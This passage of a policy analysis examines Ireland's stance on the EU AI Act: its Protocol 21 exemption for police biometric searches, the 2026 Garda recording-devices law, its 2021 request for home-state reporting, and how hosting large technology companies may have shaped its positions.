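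The exemption began to matter when the Irish government decided in June 2023 to let the police, An Garda Síochána, use biometric technology. It published an outline bill on 14 December 2023, days after the political agreement on the AI Act. The outline would have had a senior police officer approve applications to use biometric identification. The parliamentary justice committee wanted a District Court judge to decide them instead, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Committee wants clarity on garda FRT use* (2024).

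The full bill appeared in December 2025 and replaced "biometric identification" with "biometric analysis", a term the AI Act does not use. McLaughlin (2025), in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, an analysis for the parliament's library, wrote that the main difference was the use of a database, with identification comparing a person against a database of named individuals, whereas analysis compares material that gardaí have gathered in an investigation. She warned that the new term left it unclear how the AI Act would classify the technology, and therefore which duties applied.

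The President signed the bill on 16 July 2026 (President of Ireland, *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025*, 2026). The *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) allows gardaí to search material only retrospectively, mainly to investigate offences punishable by at least five years in prison, to protect state security or to find missing people. One member of Garda personnel must review the results and judge them reliable enough before the force uses them. The law excludes fingerprints and DNA samples taken under existing legislation, which were among the data types that worried Irish officials in 2022.

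Gardaí need no approval from a court or other independent body for a search. If they follow the law and its code of practice, their search is presumed necessary and proportionate. The powers start only when the minister makes an order, and no such order was publicly known by early December 2026. Both houses of parliament must also approve the code of practice.

### Would a search of stored footage need authorisation?

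Suppose a man robs a shop in Cork and gardaí collect 600 hours of video from nearby cameras. One frame shows his face clearly, and they use facial recognition to find every other frame that shows it. The footage leads them to a car park, where they find a name in the records. They then search the previous week's footage for the named man, to see whether he had visited the shop before.

Article 26(10) of the AI Act requires police who use retrospective biometric identification in a targeted search for a suspect to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review.

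The government answers that neither search is identification. O'Callaghan told the Seanad, the upper house, in June 2026 that identification involves checking a database of biometric information, while analysis filters or sorts material to speed up an investigation. Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports this answer and his remark that the AI Act has direct effect whatever the Irish parliament does. He also told senators that the bill drew its own distinction "irrespective of what the AI Act says", a comment the lawyer Simon McGarr quotes in The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement*.

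McGarr argues that matching one picture of a face to another is identification under the AI Act, even if the police don't have a name for the person. In *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*, Costello and Cronin also object that Irish law counts only databases of named individuals, a limit the EU definition does not contain. Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, accused the government of using the new term to "sidestep" European law.

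As the critics say, Ireland cannot narrow an EU definition by writing its own. But the EU definition applies only if the police are trying to establish someone's identity and compare their data with that of individuals "stored in a database". The government could argue that following an unknown face through a collection of video does neither. The argument is weaker for the search of the previous week's footage, because gardaí are then trying to establish that a figure in the video is a particular, named man.

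Even if both searches count as identification, Article 26(10) exempts from authorisation the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The exemption probably covers the search that starts from a frame of the robbery. It does not cover the search for the named man, so EU law would require authorisation for that search unless Protocol 21 exempts Ireland. The Digital Omnibus also postponed Article 26, along with other high-risk rules, so the requirement should not apply before December 2027 in any case.

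Public debate has largely overlooked the Protocol. O'Callaghan's reported answers rely on the Irish definition, while McGarr, Costello and Cronin treat the EU safeguards as binding without discussing recital 40. Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage* does mention that Ireland is not automatically bound by all the policing rules.

On William Fry's broad reading, gardaí would need no authorisation under the AI Act. On the narrower reading, the exemption does not apply where Ireland has joined police cooperation that requires compliance with the rules. Ireland has joined some cooperation of this kind. O'Callaghan told the Dáil that the country is bound by the Prüm decisions, which let European police forces search one another's records. If gardaí investigate a robbery alone, no such cooperation is involved, so the exemption probably applies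 and the 48-hour rule does not. Someone could still argue that a purely domestic investigation is not "cooperation" and so never qualifies for the exemption. No court ruling on the point has been found.

The exemption is weakest when gardaí search on behalf of foreign police, because cross-border work is where Ireland is most likely to have joined an EU scheme and so to be bound by the authorisation rule. After the Dáil had passed the bill in May 2026, the government amended it in the Seanad to allow these searches for any criminal offence, however minor. In The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, McGarr warns that a foreign force could avoid seeking a judge's approval at home by sending its footage to Ireland. The law may limit this, because it requires gardaí to have obtained the material in the course of the relevant investigation.

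Recital 40 does not mention the two-person rule in Article 14(5), so that rule binds Ireland if the searches count as remote identification. Irish law requires only one reviewer. The government could argue that the Oireachtas considered two reviewers disproportionate, but the Irish Act does not expressly say so.

### The 2025 review and the 2026 letter

Ireland's exemption may shrink, because each new form of police cooperation it joins could make some of the AI Act's policing rules apply to it. A review of Protocol 21 that the Department of Justice published in May 2025 recommended keeping the Protocol, and O'Callaghan cited Ireland's common law system and its Common Travel Area with the United Kingdom as reasons. But the review also recommended that Ireland take part in EU justice measures by default, opt out only for concrete and well-defined national interests, and re-examine every measure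 it had stayed out of. The government approved the main recommendations.

The government is preparing a separate bill to let gardaí identify people from a database, both in stored footage and live. It has also promised that the purposes of live identification "will comply with Article 5" of the AI Act (gov.ie, *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation*), although that rule may not bind it.

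In January 2026 Ireland led other governments in a letter to the Commission, which was drafting guidelines on the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reported that they asked the Commission to give specific consideration to police uses such as biometric identification and not to undermine law enforcement capabilities. The letter, whose text is not public, was backed by 23 member states. Ireland had a direct interest despite its exemption, because the rules on which systems are high-risk, and most of the resulting duties, rest on Article 114 and bind it fully.

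The letter shows that Ireland led a large group of governments on policing, but only after the Act had become law. The letter does not seem to have persuaded the Commission to interpret biometric identification narrowly. According to Costello and Cronin, the draft guidelines the Commission had published by June 2026 support a broader definition than Ireland's and treat police use of these systems as high-risk.

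## How did hosting big technology companies shape Ireland's stance, including on general-purpose AI?

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, LinkedIn, TikTok and X run their EU business from Ireland. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable general-purpose models, opened offices in Dublin after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Amazon, the main exception, has its EU headquarters in Luxembourg, but its cloud business has large data centres around Dublin.

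Big technology companies matter to Ireland more for tax than for jobs. Corporation tax brought in €15.3 billion in 2021, the first year of the AI Act talks, then €23.8 billion in 2023 and €28.1 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was more than a quarter of all tax revenue, even without the back taxes Apple owed after losing a case at the EU's Court of Justice. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, estimated that three companies paid almost half of the 2024 total. The tax authority does not name them, but most observers think Apple and Microsoft are two of the three. Foreign companies supported by the state's investment agency employed about 300,000 people in 2024, roughly one worker in nine, but many of those workers make medicines and medical devices. Apple has about 6,000 staff in Ireland.

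A country that hosts big technology companies might want light rules for AI. Ireland also has an interest in who enforces them, because answering mainly to an Irish regulator gives a company another reason to stay.

### The country-of-origin request

Ireland's interest in who enforces the rules is clearest in a 2021 comment at the start of the chapter on the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems. The comment is in a Council of the EU table that also contains French and Hungarian comments. Under draft Articles 16 and 22, a provider whose system posed a risk had to inform the authorities of every member state where it had made the system available. Under Article 23, any national authority could ask a provider to prove that its system met the requirements.

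Ireland objected that a provider might have to deal with authorities in all 27 member states. It thought this contradicted the "spirit of the country of origin principle", under which a provider must follow only the rules of the state where it is established. Ireland accepted that the AI Act would impose the same rules everywhere, but called dealing with so many regulators "potentially extremely burdensome". It suggested that providers should give information only to an authority in their home state, which would pass it on to its counterparts in the other 26. It warned that the Act was otherwise likely to hamper innovation.

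The request covers only information. Ireland did not say which authority would investigate, impose fines or order a product off the market, and it offered no legal wording. Nor did it say what would happen if the legal provider were an American parent company rather than its Dublin subsidiary. Such a provider would have no home state in the EU unless the law counted the state where its EU representative is based.

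### One incident under both schemes

A hypothetical company established in Dublin makes software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use. Ambulance services in Ireland, Germany and Poland use it. After an update, the software ranks some heart attacks too low, and two people die in Germany and one in Poland.

Under Ireland's scheme, the company would report to the Irish authority, which would inform the German, Polish and other authorities. If German officials wanted the update's test results, they would have to request them through the Irish authority. Ireland proposed no deadline for passing on a report, so German ambulance services could keep using the software until the Irish authority did so.

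Under Article 73 of the final Act, the company must report directly to the authorities in Germany and Poland, where the deaths occurred. It must report as soon as it suspects the software was a cause, and within ten days of learning of a death. Each authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission. The German authority can demand documents and order the company to correct the software or withdraw it from the German market. If it finds the problem extends beyond Germany, it informs the other governments, and the Commission settles any dispute between them. The Irish authority would probably hear from the company too, because the software is in use in Ireland, but it has no leading role.

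Ireland therefore did not get its scheme, although the burden in this example is two incident reports rather than 27. Unlike the 2021 draft, the final Act also requires authorities to give reasons when they ask a provider for proof of compliance.

### The case for one regulator, and the case against

A company with a single contact learns only one authority's procedures and prepares one set of answers. A ten-person firm in Galway selling to eight countries would save more, relative to its size, than Google. Large companies also value the arrangement. The Irish Times (2023) reported that technology companies had worried for years about individual countries seeking regulatory power. In 2025 Meta complained to an Irish minister that Hamburg's data regulator had threatened to block its plan to train AI on public posts. According to The Irish Times (2025), Meta argued that the threat, which Hamburg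 later dropped, had undermined the Irish regulator's authority.

The main drawback is that everyone else depends on how quickly and willingly one authority acts. Critics had already made this complaint about Ireland under the GDPR. That law goes further than Ireland's proposal for AI, because the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads the investigation and drafts the decision. This made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead regulator for most of the large platforms. In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. That September, weeks before the deadline for governments' comments on the AI Act, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, reported that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

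Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, disputed such counts and argued that large investigations take time because the decisions must withstand court challenges. The government pointed out that it had raised the regulator's budget to €19.1 million by 2021, and in 2022 it decided to appoint two more commissioners.

The Irish regulator's record €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 supports both sides. It shows that Ireland can impose severe penalties on a company it hosts, but the regulator had proposed only to stop Meta's data transfers, and its European counterparts, acting through their joint board, made it add the fine. They could do this because the GDPR lets other authorities object to a draft decision. In its 2021 comment on AI, Ireland did not propose a similar right to object, though it did not propose taking away the other authorities' own powers either.

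### How general-purpose AI became the main dispute

In their general approach of December 2022, governments added rules on general-purpose AI to the Commission's proposal but left most of the detail for later. ChatGPT had come out only six days before ministers adopted this position. According to a Presidency note of 28 November 2023 from the Council of the EU, governments wanted specific rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Commission would adjust the requirements through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under the supervision of national officials.

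The Parliament wanted to write the duties into the Act and apply them to foundation models before anyone built those models into a product. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes a paper opposing this, which France, Germany and Italy circulated on 18 November 2023. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and proposed a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Under the code, developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, with intended uses and the results of bias studies. Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.

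Spain, which held the Presidency, offered a compromise ten days later. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A model would be classed as having systemic risk if its training had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. Companies could follow a code of practice to show compliance, but the duties would be binding.

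Ambassadors argued over the matter on 1 December. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that France was still against tough regulation and that other countries were somewhat more flexible. The final Act kept binding duties and codes of practice. It also lowered the computing threshold for systemic risk to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier figure.

### Where Ireland stood

On 30 November 2023, the day before the ambassadors met, the Irish government answered a parliamentary question about AI regulation. According to the Oireachtas record, it said it "very much supports" harmonised rules across the EU and welcomes the risk-based approach. It added that AI had changed significantly in recent months, so the law should stay flexible. The answer also covered talks on AI at the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but did not mention foundation models, codes of conduct or the paper from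 France, Germany and Italy.

No specific Irish position on foundation models has come to light. Ireland's support for flexible rules is consistent with a voluntary code, which companies can rewrite quickly, but also with the Spanish compromise, which let the Commission update the thresholds. Earlier, on 29 June 2023, the enterprise minister told the Dáil that his department was arguing in Europe for "balance" in digital regulation (Oireachtas, 2023), which is also too general to show which approach Ireland preferred.

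Calleary told the Dáil on 7 November that the Act would regulate the use of AI and not the technology. This resembles the argument of France, Germany and Italy, but it is weak evidence that Ireland sided with them. The wording dated from August, before the dispute became acute, and accurately described the Commission's original design.

Two tables of comments on the second compromise text, due by 2 September 2022, could have revealed more about Ireland's position, but the cover page of one, a Council of the EU working paper, identifies it as Bulgaria's. The other, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), opens without a cover page or a country's name. It proposes adding cybersecurity to the law's stated purpose. It also rewrites recital 6 but keeps the exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons", which Ireland criticised a month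 later. This counts slightly against Irish authorship, and nothing in the opening pages points to Ireland.

In its note of 28 November, the Presidency also asked every government whether it could accept the compromise and whether it would exempt open-source models that posed no systemic risk. Ireland's ambassador presumably answered, but no public document records the answer.

### Why supervision went to Brussels

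The same note proposed the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Presidency argued that these rules needed oversight that was more centralised than the national system for other AI products and closely linked to scientists. It thought placing the office there would make the best use of resources. Centralising was also practical because one model can be part of thousands of products in all 27 countries, and few national regulators could hire enough people able to test it.

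Under the final Act, the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office. Developers got the single main contact that Ireland had wanted for providers of high-risk systems, but it is in Brussels rather than the country where they are established. This solved much of the problem if Ireland cared only about paperwork, but it did not keep the companies under an Irish regulator, which Ireland may also have wanted.

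Under Article 75, when the same company makes both a model and a system based on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office can supervise the system as well. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to make this power exclusive and extend it to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of those belong to companies with Irish headquarters, so the change would take work from Irish regulators. It is unclear whether Ireland supported the change.

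### Did the companies shape Ireland's comments?

Ibec, Ireland's largest business lobby, represents both multinational and Irish firms. Its paper *European AI Act* (2021) sets out its requests, which can be compared with what Ireland asked for in the same year.

| Subject | Ibec | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Too broad; exclude simple supervised machine learning | Too broad; treat trained models as fundamental |
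| "Free of errors" data | Unworkable; require best efforts | Often difficult to attain; suggest mitigating steps |
| "Fully understand" | Too demanding; require appropriate understanding | May not be feasible; be flexible |
| Register of high-risk systems | Reconsider it | A mandatory register may help |
| Technical documentation | Too extensive; may expose trade secrets | Cover hardware too |
| General-purpose tools | Ease duties on makers who cannot control later uses | No known request |
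| Reporting only to the home state | No request | Requested |

Ireland and Ibec shared several complaints, but these were common across Europe, so their disagreements are more informative. Ibec's proposed exclusion for supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with known answers, could have freed many decision trees from the Act. Ireland warned in 2022 against letting decision trees escape it. Ibec also wanted relief for companies that offer general-purpose tools, open-source models or access to a model through other software. This would have helped several companies with Irish headquarters, but it does not appear in Ireland's known comments.

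Of Ireland's requests, home-state reporting served the companies headquartered there most directly, but Ibec's paper does not include it. Ibec asked for better cooperation between regulators, and objected that any country could order a product off the market even if the product complied with the Act. The paper dates from November 2021, after the October deadline for governments' comments, so Irish officials are unlikely to have worked from the finished text. They may still have known Ibec's views, because Ibec had taken part in the consultations on the Commission's White Paper and Ireland's AI strategy.

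Known contacts between technology companies and the Irish government during the talks include the following:

- **May to August 2022.** Google declared lobbying on subjects including Ireland's digital strategy, online safety and carbon-free energy, and Amazon's cloud business on public procurement and data centres, according to The Irish Times' *Busy times for tech lobbyists as they rack up register returns* (2022).
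- **First half of 2023.** Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, contacted Leo Varadkar, the Taoiseach (prime minister), and Simon Coveney, the enterprise minister. The Irish Times reported that the subjects included resources for the online safety regulator.
- **May 2023.** Meta declared that it had lobbied three senior ministers on sending data to the United States, as reported in The Irish Times' *Facebook owner Meta lobbied Taoiseach, Tánaiste and others on EU-US data transfers* (2023).
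- **September to December 2023.** Meta spoke to Coveney, TikTok met a senior official and Huawei met Calleary. These contacts appear in requests for records in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Freedom of Information Log* (2024).

None of these descriptions mentions the AI Act. The most interesting contact is Coveney's call with Meta on 31 October 2023, a week after the fourth trilogue. The department released some records of that call to a journalist in February 2024, and they might show whether the Act came up.

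The lobbying register also covers only contacts with politicians and the most senior officials, so a company could have discussed a draft article with the more junior officials who prepare comments without having to declare it. Companies could also reach the negotiators without going through the Irish government. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how large technology companies lobbied on foundation models at EU level during the trilogues.

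The better-documented contacts on AI came too late to affect the Act. On 27 June 2024, five weeks after ministers adopted the law, Clegg emailed the next Taoiseach, Simon Harris, to recommend an open approach to AI development, according to The Irish Times' *Meta executive told Taoiseach Europe should have open approach to AI development* (2024). OpenAI met department officials that September and October, partly to learn how Ireland would enforce the new rules, according to The Currency (2025). The Irish Times also reported that in March 2025 Meta asked Peter Burke, by then the enterprise minister, for a pause on new technology regulation and suggested that Ireland use its 2026 Presidency to make the EU "better for business". These requests may help explain Ireland's later choices on data protection, but not its comments of 2021 and 2022.

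Officials knew how much tax the companies paid and could have protected the headquarters without being lobbied. Ireland's request for home-state reporting fits that explanation well, as does its wish to separate banned manipulation from ordinary web advertising, which is how Google and Meta earn most of their money. But Ireland probably wasn't acting mainly for those companies, because in 2020 it had asked the EU to treat AI that delivers or moderates online content as high-risk, which would have put heavy duties on Google, Meta and TikTok.

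Most of Ireland's other requests can be explained without reference to the technology headquarters it hosts, since the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic host far fewer and also worried about broad definitions and excessive burden. The open resistance to binding rules on foundation models came from larger countries with their own developers to protect, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

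Even the country-of-origin principle had support beyond Ireland. Ireland belongs to the D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries that defended the principle while the Commission was preparing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Irish officials may simply have applied a familiar policy to the AI Act. But the policy matters more to Ireland than to most of the group, because it makes Ireland the home regulator for many of the largest companies.
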